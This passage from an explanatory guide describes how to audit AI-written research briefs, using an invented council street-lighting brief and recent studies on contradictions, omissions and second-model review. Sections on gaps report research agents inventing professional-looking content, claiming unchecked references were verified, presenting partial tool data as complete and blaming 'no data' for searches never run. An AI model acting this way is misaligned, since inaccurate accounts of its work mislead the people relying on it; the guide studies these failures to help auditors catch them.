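| 36 | Cost of replacing all the lights | 1.5 million | dollars | April 2026 | Council budget paper |

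Sorting the table by what each figure measures puts claims 11 and 36 next to each other. A program can then recalculate whatever follows from the other rows:

4,200 × $500 = $2,100,000

That agrees with claim 11 and rules out claim 36. It would rule out claim 36 even if the brief had never mentioned $2.1 million, whereas comparing pairs of claims would not. Claims 3 and 36 are compatible if a light costs $357, and claims 12 and 36 are compatible if the town has 3,000 lights, but all three claims cannot be true together. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets can contain many more than three claims, so a brief can pass every pairwise comparison and still contradict itself.

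Models are useful for finding the numbers, but ordinary code should do the arithmetic. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 separately list the numerical statements in a scientific paper, and GPT-4.1 rereads them. Code then runs eleven kinds of check, including whether a column adds up to its printed total, whether percentages sum to 100, and whether the abstract agrees with the body. Another of the eleven checks a percentage of a stated quantity, and would have applied to the contradictory loyalty-point figures in the withdrawn EY Canada report.

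An experiment in *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) supports the table method. Models received 700 memos containing 2,500 statements, and 15 of the memos conflicted with facts established elsewhere. To succeed, a model had to name all 15 and no others. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44% of the time when it read the memos directly. When it collected the facts in a table and checked them with a script, it succeeded every time, at half the cost. With a similarity search it succeeded only 6% of the time, because finding a conflicting memo required combining facts from two others. Results also depended on the model. With the same tools, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 64% and Kimi K2.6 never succeeded. Real briefs are likely to be harder to turn into a table than memos built for a test.

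### Disagreements between sources

Many verifiers pass a claim if any one source supports it, so they miss a second source that contradicts it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, instead label each source separately as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if it has at least one source on each side, and the balance is:

share contradicting = contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources)

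For claim 11, the supplier's quotation supports the figure and the budget paper contradicts it, so the share is 1/2. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method found 90% of the conflicts in a test of 2,293 examples, and 98% of its flags were right. More than half of those examples came from datasets built by inserting false answers into passages, and these conflicts may be easier to spot than natural disagreements. The method also compares every claim with every source, so the invented brief would need 600 comparisons if it had 15 sources.

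Naturally occurring contradictions are common enough to justify checking for them. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that searches for 25% of unambiguous questions returned contradictory evidence. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used an agent called CLAIRE to check 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. The researchers give the rate as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE misses some contradictions, but with the sample's margin of error the safe minimum is 1.6%.

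In a larger set of Wikipedia contradictions that Semnani and colleagues collected, 54.7% were numerical, and many of those were off by one, often in a date. CLAIRE, running on GPT-4o, classified 69.3% of the facts in the test set correctly, compared with 59% for labeling every fact consistent. It was more useful as an assistant, helping eight experienced editors find 64.7% more inconsistencies than they found without it in the same time.

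AI research assistants often read both sides of a disagreement without mentioning the disagreement in their reports. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 then wrote reports on the risks they found, working either alone or in a team with a lead agent that could delegate reading to workers.

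| Arrangement | Agents read both figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 13.2% |

When delegation was required, the agents read more of the evidence, but the workers passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the conflicting pairs they had read between them. They were especially likely to leave out a conflict when two workers had each read one of the figures. An auditor with the research record can recover these conflicts by building the table of figures from the agents' notes as well as from the brief.

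Detection was probably low partly because the agents' ordinary instructions didn't mention the planted conflicts. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on tax problems with contradictory inputs. The models declined to answer at most 15% of the time when asked to solve the problems, but flagged 75–83% of the contradictions when asked to verify the inputs. They wrongly flagged only 2.5% of sound inputs. This is a good reason to check for contradictions in a separate step instead of trusting the assistant to mention them.

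An auditor who reads only the brief and its sources will not find contradicting documents that the assistant missed. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can summarise its sources faithfully when the sources themselves are one-sided, and Venkit and colleagues included one-sided answers among the faults they measured. The auditor therefore has to search for the opposite of each important claim. For claim 31, that dimming streets does not increase accidents, the queries might include "accidents rose after street lights dimmed" and "council reverses street-light dimming".

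### Conclusions that do not follow

A brief's conclusion can fail to follow from its claims even when those claims agree with each other and with their sources. *ReportLogic* (2026), a study of the logic of deep research reports, describes a report that says policy "promotes expansion" of a market for laboratory devices without naming any grant, programme or rule that would lead people to buy them.

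To check a conclusion, the auditor lists the claims it depends on and asks a model whether the conclusion would follow if they were all true. As in the citation check, the model should use only what it is given. If the conclusion involves numbers, code should recalculate it. Suppose claim 38 of the invented brief says that LEDs would save $210,000 a year, and claim 40 concludes that the new lights would pay for themselves within five years.

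$2,100,000 / $210,000 = 10 years

$1,500,000 / $210,000 ≈ 7 years

Claim 40 is wrong at either price, so settling the disagreement between claims 11 and 36 would not fix it.

### Real and apparent contradictions

Two different numbers contradict each other only if they describe the same thing. Similarly, Sami and colleagues count two rules as contradictory only if some situation falls under both, so a leave policy for faculty is compatible with a stricter one for temporary staff.

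| What differs | Two statements that can both be true |
|---|---|
| Date | Electricity cost 14 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2023 and 19 cents in 2025. |
| Population | LEDs save 50% on main roads and 30% on residential streets. |
| Definition | King Fahd International is the largest airport by land area, and Atlanta's is the busiest by passengers. |
| Unit | The town would save 1.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 1,200 megawatt-hours. |
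| Precision | The town has 4,187 street lights, or about 4,200. |

If two sources disagree because their dates differ, one may still be out of date, as with the two editions of the lighting guidance. CLAIRE's false alarms included differences in rounding and time period, and different people or places with the same name. A difference in detail also isn't a conflict under the grading instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026).

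Some figures in the Wikipedia study seem to contradict each other. The overall rate is 3.3%, but the rates given for individual subjects range from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history. An overall rate can't be lower than every rate that goes into it, so either other subjects have rates below 3.3%, or the two sets of figures measure different things.

Zahweh and colleagues have the model match the subject, the quantity and the period before it decides whether two passages disagree. This works best on single claims. A version of this method with four conditions found 86% of contradictions when the new passage contained one claim, but only 52% when it contained six, because it settled on one pair of claims and ignored the rest. The model also needs the full page. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) found search extracts that seemed to disagree about when Toyota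 "first came", giving 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, these dates referred to different events, such as the first car and the founding of particular divisions.

For claims 11 and 36, the auditor would open both documents. Suppose the quotation covers lamps and installation, while the budget paper lists $1.5 million for "replacement of all street lights", with a note at the back that installation is extra. The sources then differ only in what they include in the cost. The brief's sentences still contradict each other, because each figure is written as the cost of replacing all the lights.

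### What the brief should say

The right wording depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues recommend using the newer figure when the other is outdated, combining answers that are true of different things, and presenting both sides neutrally when the dispute is real. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled conflicting opinions properly in only 36.2% of cases, but in 73.3% when it first had to name the type of conflict. Telling a model to be balanced may help less. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini write reports from conflicting sources, detailed instructions to acknowledge disagreement lowered the share of claims in conflict only from 51.3% to 50.2%. Their measure may understate the improvement, though, because it can count "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as two one-sided claims.

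Someone making a decision also needs to know which source is stronger and why. The number of sources on each side is a poor guide. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, but not chewing it, then switched to the wrong answer after seeing that several authoritative-looking pages disagreed. A document that states an answer directly can mislead too. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one ordinary-looking document with a wrong answer to a set of truthful records, and research agents did not consistently check that answer against the records. A better test is which source is closest to the original record, covers the whole question and applies to the right date.

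On that basis, the council's brief could replace claims 11 and 36 with this:

> Replacing all 4,200 street lights would cost about $2.1 million including installation, according to the supplier's quotation of May 2026. The council's April budget paper gives $1.5 million, but that excludes installation. The quotation is the better guide because it is more recent and covers the whole job.

If the auditor had found no reason for the difference, the brief should give both prices and say the gap is unexplained. If the assistant silently deleted one price, the contradiction would be gone, but the council could budget $600,000 too little.

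## Finding gaps the brief does not mention

The invented brief doesn't answer the council's question about maintenance costs. The checks described so far would not reveal this omission, because each one starts from something the assistant wrote or cited. To find a gap the brief doesn't mention, the auditor has to work out what the brief should contain without relying on the brief itself.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can challenge a wrong item on a list, but finding a missing item means writing the list again. They planted both kinds of error in lists of acceptable answers, and models spotted the wrong additions six to seven times as often as the omissions. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, the detection rates were 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the omission figure's margin of error includes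 zero.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example from the invented brief | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| A question left unanswered | No claim covers maintenance costs. | The council's request |
| A failed search that nobody reported | The assistant tried to open the police accident records, got an error page, and left out local accidents. | The log of searches and opened pages |
| Contrary evidence left out | The assistant read about a town where accidents rose after dimming, but the brief has only claim 31, that dimming does not increase accidents. | The assistant's notes, or a fresh search |
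| A missing qualifier or method | Claim 38 gives a saving of $210,000 a year without the lighting hours it assumes. | The cited source, or a list of what such a figure needs |

An unanswered question is harder to spot when the brief answers a similar one. According to *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), deep research agents given a vague request may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without saying that information was missing. If the invented brief had a paragraph on how long LEDs last in general, a hurried official might think it covered maintenance.

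### How well models notice missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested models on an easy version of this task. The researchers deleted about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed each model both versions and asked which lines were missing. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 70%. On poems, GPT-4.1 mini scored only 30% at finding deleted lines, but nearly 99.5% at finding inserted lines from Harry Potter.

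The researchers' explanation is that these models work by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves nothing to attend to. Writing "missing line" wherever they had cut something raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 67% to 83%. An auditor can't add these markers without already knowing where the gaps are.

Those models are now old, and in June 2026 the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14. A newer test, *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), tested nine models on images with an essential part missing. GPT-6.1 Sol detected the absence in 47% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70%, compared with 97.6% for people. Results on images may not apply to briefs, but they are a reason not to assume that newer models no longer have the problem.

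A text test published in November 2026 is closer to an audit, because the models saw only the altered version. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers and ran the papers through general models and two commercial review tools. Models found the first set of errors too easily, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence explaining how one study calculated its main measure.

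| System | Run in 2026 | Planted errors found | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink (commercial tool) | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
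| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial tool) | June | 30 | 125 |

The general models tend to miss different errors, so together they found 91 of them, and the commercial tools brought the total to 93. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions. For example, no system detected that Litvak had removed from one paper the authors' statements about registering their plans in advance and about reporting every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

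The study measured recall but not precision. Nobody checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right, so GPT-5.5's 512 comments could include many false alarms. A model decided which comments matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked only a few of its decisions. Litvak also didn't check all 100 planted errors by hand, so some may not be real errors. After the first attempt, Litvak made the errors harder to find, so 71% doesn't estimate what share of ordinary errors a model would find.

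The seven misses are more informative than the totals because all seven were deletions. The paper doesn't give the number of deletions among the 100 errors, so readers can't calculate recall for deletions. But if half of the errors were deletions, and deletions were no harder to find than the rest, the chance that all seven misses would be deletions is below 1%.

### A checklist written before reading the brief

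Psychologists expect a paper to include the statements that Litvak removed, so a reviewer working from a list of expected statements would probably have noticed they were missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this kind of approach on notes of medical consultations. They made 293 notes, each with one fact removed, and had a model compare each note with the transcript. When the model judged the note as a whole, the best of eight designs scored the damaged note below the intact one 63% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When facts were added or altered instead, the eight designs did so 79–94% of the time.

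The model detected more omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of them. One program, which made its list without seeing the note, flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound ones. A single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. When the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, the single prompt caught 4 of 57 cases and the program caught none.

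Most of the improvement came from giving a separate verdict on each fact. In one comparison, a model that gave one overall score ranked the two notes correctly 57% of the time without the list and 63% with it. With a similar list and a present-or-absent verdict for every fact, accuracy was 79%. An overall coverage score also hides omissions in the final report. Notes with a missing fact covered 92.9% of the facts on average, compared with 95.3% for sound notes.

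A brief has no transcript, so the auditor has to use the request to list what the brief should cover. The auditor should write this list before opening the brief, because the brief's headings would otherwise be likely to shape it. The list should include the council's questions and anything else a useful answer would need. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, OPPO's AI Agent Team (2025) had experts write checklists covering both for FINDER, a benchmark of 100 research tasks with 419 checklist items. The systems tested passed between 45% and 72% of the items.

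For the invented brief, the checklist and its results could look like this.

| Item, written from the request | Verdict | Evidence in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of buying and installing the new lights | Present | Claims 11 and 36, which contradict each other |
| Yearly cost of maintaining the new lights | Absent | None |
| Yearly cost of maintaining the present lights | Absent | None |
| Electricity saving, with the price and lighting hours behind it | Partial | Claims 28 and 38, but no lighting hours |
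| Effect on road safety | Present | Claim 31, which cites a retracted paper |
| Time until the lights pay for themselves | Present | Claim 40, which ignores maintenance |

The missing maintenance costs matter because claim 40 depends on them. The electricity saving alone would repay $2.1 million in ten years. Suppose the new lights also cost $40,000 a year less to maintain than the old ones, or $40,000 more:

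$2,100,000 / ($210,000 + $40,000) = 8.4 years

$2,100,000 / ($210,000 − $40,000) ≈ 12.4 years

A "present" verdict means only that there is something to check. *Beyond Omission* (2026) warns that counting omissions does not catch an answer that gives a safeguard without its condition, a step without its check, or a wrong value. The "partial" verdict catches some of these cases, and the source checks have to catch the rest.

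A checklist also misses whatever its writer didn't think of, and models are poor at writing complete lists. In Chen and colleagues' test with simple rules and short word lists, Qwen2.5 models had an F1 of 0.60 to 0.77 when judging whether each word belonged, but only 0.26 to 0.48 when listing the words that did. Extra reasoning closed a similar gap for GPT-5.1, but only where a compact rule defined the answer. No such rule defines what a council needs to know about street lights, so someone who knows the subject should add to any list a model writes.

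The length of the list matters too. FINDER has only three to five items per task. *LifeSearch* (2026), which uses about 20, found that a fluent report could cover the broad topic while omitting figures, dates or sources the user had asked for. But a long list with no ranking produces false alarms. One of Fox and colleagues' methods checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of sound notes, because no real note contains every fact. The auditor should use written criteria to mark the essential items while writing the list. Two models that graded the importance of medical facts without such criteria agreed only slightly more often than chance.

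### A second search without sight of the brief

A second search can find things that neither the council nor the auditor thought to ask about. Another assistant, or the same one in a new session, gets the council's question but not the brief, and returns its main findings with sources. The auditor then looks for each finding in the brief. In the invented case, the second search might find a rule that old lamps containing mercury must go to a special disposal site, which would add a cost missing from the brief's claims. *DRBench Pro* (2026) similarly grades research agents against hidden checklists, which it builds from a map of connected facts about the subject, independently of the reports.

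The second search can also turn up contrary evidence, but both searches can miss the same document. In *EchoSpec* (2026), copies of a claim filled the top search results and made agents stop early. The agents reached the primary evidence in 53–72% of runs when there was one copy, and in 20–31% when there were eight. A second assistant using the same search engine could easily stop at the same copies, so it should use a different engine and look for original records. Even then, a web search won't find a maintenance contract that exists only in the council's files.

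### Gaps filled with invented content

Sometimes a brief seems to cover an item only because the assistant made up the answer. OPPO's team sorted the failures in about 1,000 research reports into 14 categories. The largest category, with 18.95% of failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-looking content with no factual support. The second largest, with 16.30%, was failure to gather enough outside information. These percentages are shares of all failures, not of reports, so they don't show how many reports contain made-up content. The word "strategic" also suggests an intention that nobody can establish from a report.

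The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* gives examples from the study. One system produced a claim that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year over 20 years, although such specific data isn't public. Another produced a list of 24 references with a statement that all had been verified, but several links were dead. When a system's plan called for a database it couldn't access, it tended to fill the blank sections anyway.

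The FINDER study tested 2025 systems such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, but newer experiments have found similar behaviour. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail in 2,100 runs and compared the agents' answers with the truth. DeepSeek-V4 confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 5.5% of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%. The type of failure mattered more than the model. Agents usually admitted the failure when a tool refused access, and confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15% of those runs, compared with 38% when the tool returned part of the data as if nothing were wrong.

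In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although the agent had added up real numbers and was wrong only in presenting them as complete. This kind of error is particularly hard to spot in a brief because the figure comes from the source.

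Search engines create the same problem by returning their closest matches even when nothing in their index answers the question. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant passages from a search index and measured how often models answered "I don't know". They also tried instructing the models to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence, and using a search tool that returned a message when it found nothing reliable. The results are averaged over two sets of general-knowledge questions.

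| Model | Ordinary search | With the instruction | With the "nothing found" message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | nearly 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% |

The two newest models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, almost always answered from memory. With the ordinary search, Opus 5.5 was right 41% of the time without having seen any supporting passage, but a reader couldn't have told the correct answers from the wrong ones. Memory also doesn't help with local details such as the maintenance costs of one town's street lights.

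Other tests also found that models react weakly to missing evidence. In *EchoSpec*, every model declined to answer only 5–10 percentage points more often when the primary evidence was missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), eight models abstained about five percentage points more often on average when the right option was removed from multiple-choice questions. Across the 17 models in *AgentAbstain* (2026), missing information was about 1.5 times as hard to detect as the lack of a suitable tool.

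Training may partly explain why briefs leave gaps unmentioned. If every training question has an answer, and the scoring treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing. *EchoSpec* reports that this kind of training cut the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen2.5-7B declined from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

### Comparing the search log with the text

An auditor who has the log can find both invented answers and failed searches. For each search, the auditor notes what the assistant was looking for, what came back, and which claim or admitted gap in the brief resulted. If nothing in the brief matches a search, the assistant may have dropped that topic. A figure that appears in the brief but in no tool's output may be invented. It may also be a total the assistant calculated, so code has to recalculate totals before anyone flags them. Kaynar and colleagues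 combined checks like these with a second model that supervised the agent, and the share of wrong or unsupported answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

The log might show why the brief omits maintenance costs. If the assistant never searched for them, a new search is needed. If it searched and found nothing, the brief needs a sentence stating that no figure was found. If it found a figure and left it out, the figure needs to be added.

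A log can show no errors even when a search has failed. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then describes as "the records". In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on fictional data, so the values could only come from the tool. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool reported success but had blacked out the value, the model did one or the other 45.3% of the time. The auditor should therefore check what each search returned as well as its status.

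An empty result can also mean that the assistant used the wrong word. In *SilentProbe* (2026), agents queried databases with terms such as "information security" that the databases didn't use. Of 94 runs that ended with no rows, the agent falsely reported that nothing existed in 41% and invented a figure in 12%. In eleven runs the agent tried another term, but it never recovered any data.

A log can't reveal evidence that the assistant never looked for. The grading instructions in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) tell the judge to check whether the agent searched enough and whether it reported the search honestly. One example is an agent that skips a search for datasets and then uses "no data" as an excuse to fall back on a synthetic model.

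### Requiring a statement of what is missing

The simplest precaution is to have the assistant list what it looked for and didn't find. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to state before answering whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Misleading answers fell from 97 of 688 to 6. The researchers attribute the drop to giving the model a named alternative to answering. The instruction in Chandradevan and colleagues' test had a much smaller effect on the newest Claude models, so an auditor shouldn't rely on the assistant to report every gap.

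A vague line about "limited data" does little to help the council. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) scores gap reports on whether they identify the missing information, the restricted area that holds it and the claims it affects. In one example, the documents an agent may read support buying a company, but a restricted annex shows an uninsured liability that should stop the purchase. On such tasks, GPT-4o presented incomplete evidence as complete only about 5% of the time, and Claude Opus never did. But their gap reports scored 0.65 and 0.74 out of 1, so they often left out something the reader would need. In the purchase example, one of the permitted documents also mentions that restricted material exists, a hint that ordinary web research seldom provides.

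Adapted to the invented brief, the statement could read:

> The assistant did not establish the maintenance costs. It ran two searches and tried to open the supplier's maintenance schedule, but got an error. It did not search the council's existing contracts. Claim 40, on when the lights would pay for themselves, therefore excludes maintenance costs.

The auditor should check this statement against the log like any other claim, because a brief may say "not found" when no search took place. If the log supports the statement, an official can ask the supplier for the schedule.

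## Choosing a second model to review the brief

Each check described so far looks for one kind of fault. A second reviewer is a model that reads the whole finished brief and lists errors of any kind. An auditor has four main options.

| Reviewer | What it shares with the writer of the brief |
|---|---|
| The same model in the same conversation | Its training, plus the notes and reasoning behind the brief |
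| The same model in a new session, without that conversation (fresh-session review) | Its training |
| Another model from the same developer | Probably much of its training data and methods |
| A model from another developer (the usual form of cross-model review) | Much of the same public text, but not the developer's own methods |

### Reasons to expect a difference

A model that reviews its brief in the same conversation still has its earlier reasoning in its context. Suppose the council's assistant misread the neighbouring town's energy report and noted "60% cut in electricity". If it then checks claim 14 of the invented brief in the same conversation, the claim will match its mistaken note. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models tend to rate the same output more favourably in the conversation that produced it than in a new one. Telling a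 model that it had written the text made little difference, so leaving out the author's name isn't enough, and an auditor has to start a new session.

A new session removes the notes, but the model's training stays the same. If the model learned from old web pages that national guidance recommends full brightness all night, it may write claim 22 in one session and approve it in the next. A model from another developer may have learned from the same pages.

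In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake, testing more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. After adjusting for accuracy and other traits, pairs from the same company agreed more often, by two percentage points on that leaderboard and seven on a larger one. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to almost every question that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

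The developer's name is therefore only a rough guide to how independent a reviewer is. The 60% figure doesn't apply to briefs, because a multiple-choice question can have one plausible wrong option that every model picks, while a reviewer of a brief usually fails by missing something.

### Ten kinds of review compared

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) offers the most direct comparison of these options. In its experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. The same model then planted five errors in each, including a factual error, a contradiction and an omission, for 150 in total.

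Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the artifacts in four ways. Three outside models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) each reviewed them with and without the request that had produced the artifact. Each of these ten conditions covered all 30 artifacts three times, for a total of 900 sessions. The averages below leave out 14 sessions that failed and 30 whose records Song did not trust.

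| Reviewer | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the request | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
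| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, with the request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Song calculated F1 for each session and averaged the results, so the F1 column differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the precision and recall columns. Precision looks poor partly because any flag that didn't match a planted error counted as wrong, even if it correctly identified another defect.

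Most of the differences in F1 could be due to chance, including GPT-5.4's lead over a fresh session of Claude and the fresh session's lead over the original conversation. Only the last row differs significantly from fresh-session review, which is a reason not to ask a model to "check again" in the same conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

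The choice mattered more when Song combined the errors found by two reviews. The reviewers in these pairs saw only the artifact.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh session of Claude and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair's lead of 14 percentage points is statistically significant, with a margin of error from 7 to 22. But when Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the lead shrank to about four points (82 errors against 76, out of 145), with a margin of error from −2 to 10. This comparison leaves out one artifact because a GPT-5.4 session failed. So the experiment can't show whether the gain comes from using two different models or just from using GPT-5.4.

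None of the ten conditions used another Anthropic model, so the experiment also says nothing about reviewers from the same developer.

### The arithmetic of overlap

How much a second review adds depends on how many errors it finds and how many of those the first review had already found. Let A and B be the shares of errors that the two reviewers find. Let J be the overlap, meaning the number of errors that both find divided by the number that at least one finds. Adding A and B counts the shared errors twice. If the two reviewers together find a share U, the shared errors are J × U, so A + B = U + J × U, and therefore:

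U = (A + B) / (1 + J)

In Song's mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, of which 35 were the same. J is 35/85, or 0.412:

(37.3% + 42.7%) / 1.412 = 56.7%

The formula also shows how much the overlap matters when ability is equal. Suppose two reviewers each find 50% of the errors.

| Overlap J | Where the value comes from | Found together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.522 | Average for two fresh sessions of Claude | 65.7% |
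| 0.461 | Average for Claude and GPT-5.4 | 68.4% |
| 0.412 | The mixed pair that found 85 errors | 70.8% |
| 0.333 | Two reviewers whose errors are independent | 75.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the two averages, which differ by less than three percentage points in the last column. Even the five-point difference between 65.7% and 70.8% amounts to less than half an error in a brief with eight faulty claims.

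Song's counts suggest that ability explains most of the mixed pair's lead. GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews found together. In the Claude pair, one review found 56 errors and the other no more than 37. If that weaker review had overlapped with its partner only as much as GPT-5.4 did, the pair would have found at most:

(56 + 37) / 1.412 ≈ 66

That is two more than the 64 errors the Claude pair actually found, whereas the mixed pair found 21 more than the Claude pair. Nearly all of that gain seems to have come from GPT-5.4 finding more errors rather than different ones.

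Low overlap isn't a good reason to choose a reviewer, because a reviewer that finds few errors has few in common with any other reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower average overlap with Claude (0.365) than GPT-5.4 did, but it also had the lowest recall in the experiment. Two independent reviewers who each find 80% of the errors have a higher overlap, 0.667, but together they find 96% of the errors.

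The two models in Song's mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, also did not find errors independently. Together they found 85 errors, including 35 that both found. If their findings had been independent, they would have found 96 together, with about 24 in common. Some errors are easier for every model to find. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87.

Repeating the same review may add even less. When Litvak ran each general model three times on the altered psychology papers, the extra runs found no new planted errors, but other systems found many that the best system had missed.

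### How far Song's results apply to briefs

The tutorials are the closest of Song's artifacts to a brief, and cross-model review did best on them. All six outside conditions had a higher F1 on them (30.1–42.1%) than any of the four Claude conditions (17.4–24.5%). But on code, a fresh session of Claude scored highest, with 40.7%. Song used only ten tutorials and gives no margins of error for these scores.

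In a small side experiment on news, the reviewers checked Claude's analyses of 12 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already examined, with 43 known errors. Over three runs each, GPT-5.4 found 76.7% of the errors and a fresh session of Claude found 55.8%. Together they found 86.0%, but that figure pools all six reviews. No reviewer's precision was above 15.5%, so a person would have had to read at least six or seven flags for each known error.

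GPT-5.4 found only slightly more of the omissions than Claude, 21% against 19%, so a second reviewer does not replace a checklist of what the brief should cover.

An outside model also has its own knowledge gaps. Song sorted the outside reviewers' false alarms by keyword and attributed about 9% of them to such gaps. Most of these were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. In an audit, a reviewer trained before 2026 could flag the council's April 2026 budget paper as invented, so it needs access to the sources.

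The experiment has several weaknesses that affect the comparison between models:

- Claude planted the errors itself. A mistake that a model makes unknowingly may be harder for it to see than one it inserted on purpose, so the experiment could understate the benefit of an outside reviewer.
- The Claude reviews have no raw output to check against. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file.
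- A program decided which flags matched a planted error. It could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the reviewer described a different problem, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.
- The 56.7% is the highest result among the mixed pairs, which ranged from 44.7%. The Claude pairs ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%, so every mixed pair still beat every Claude pair.

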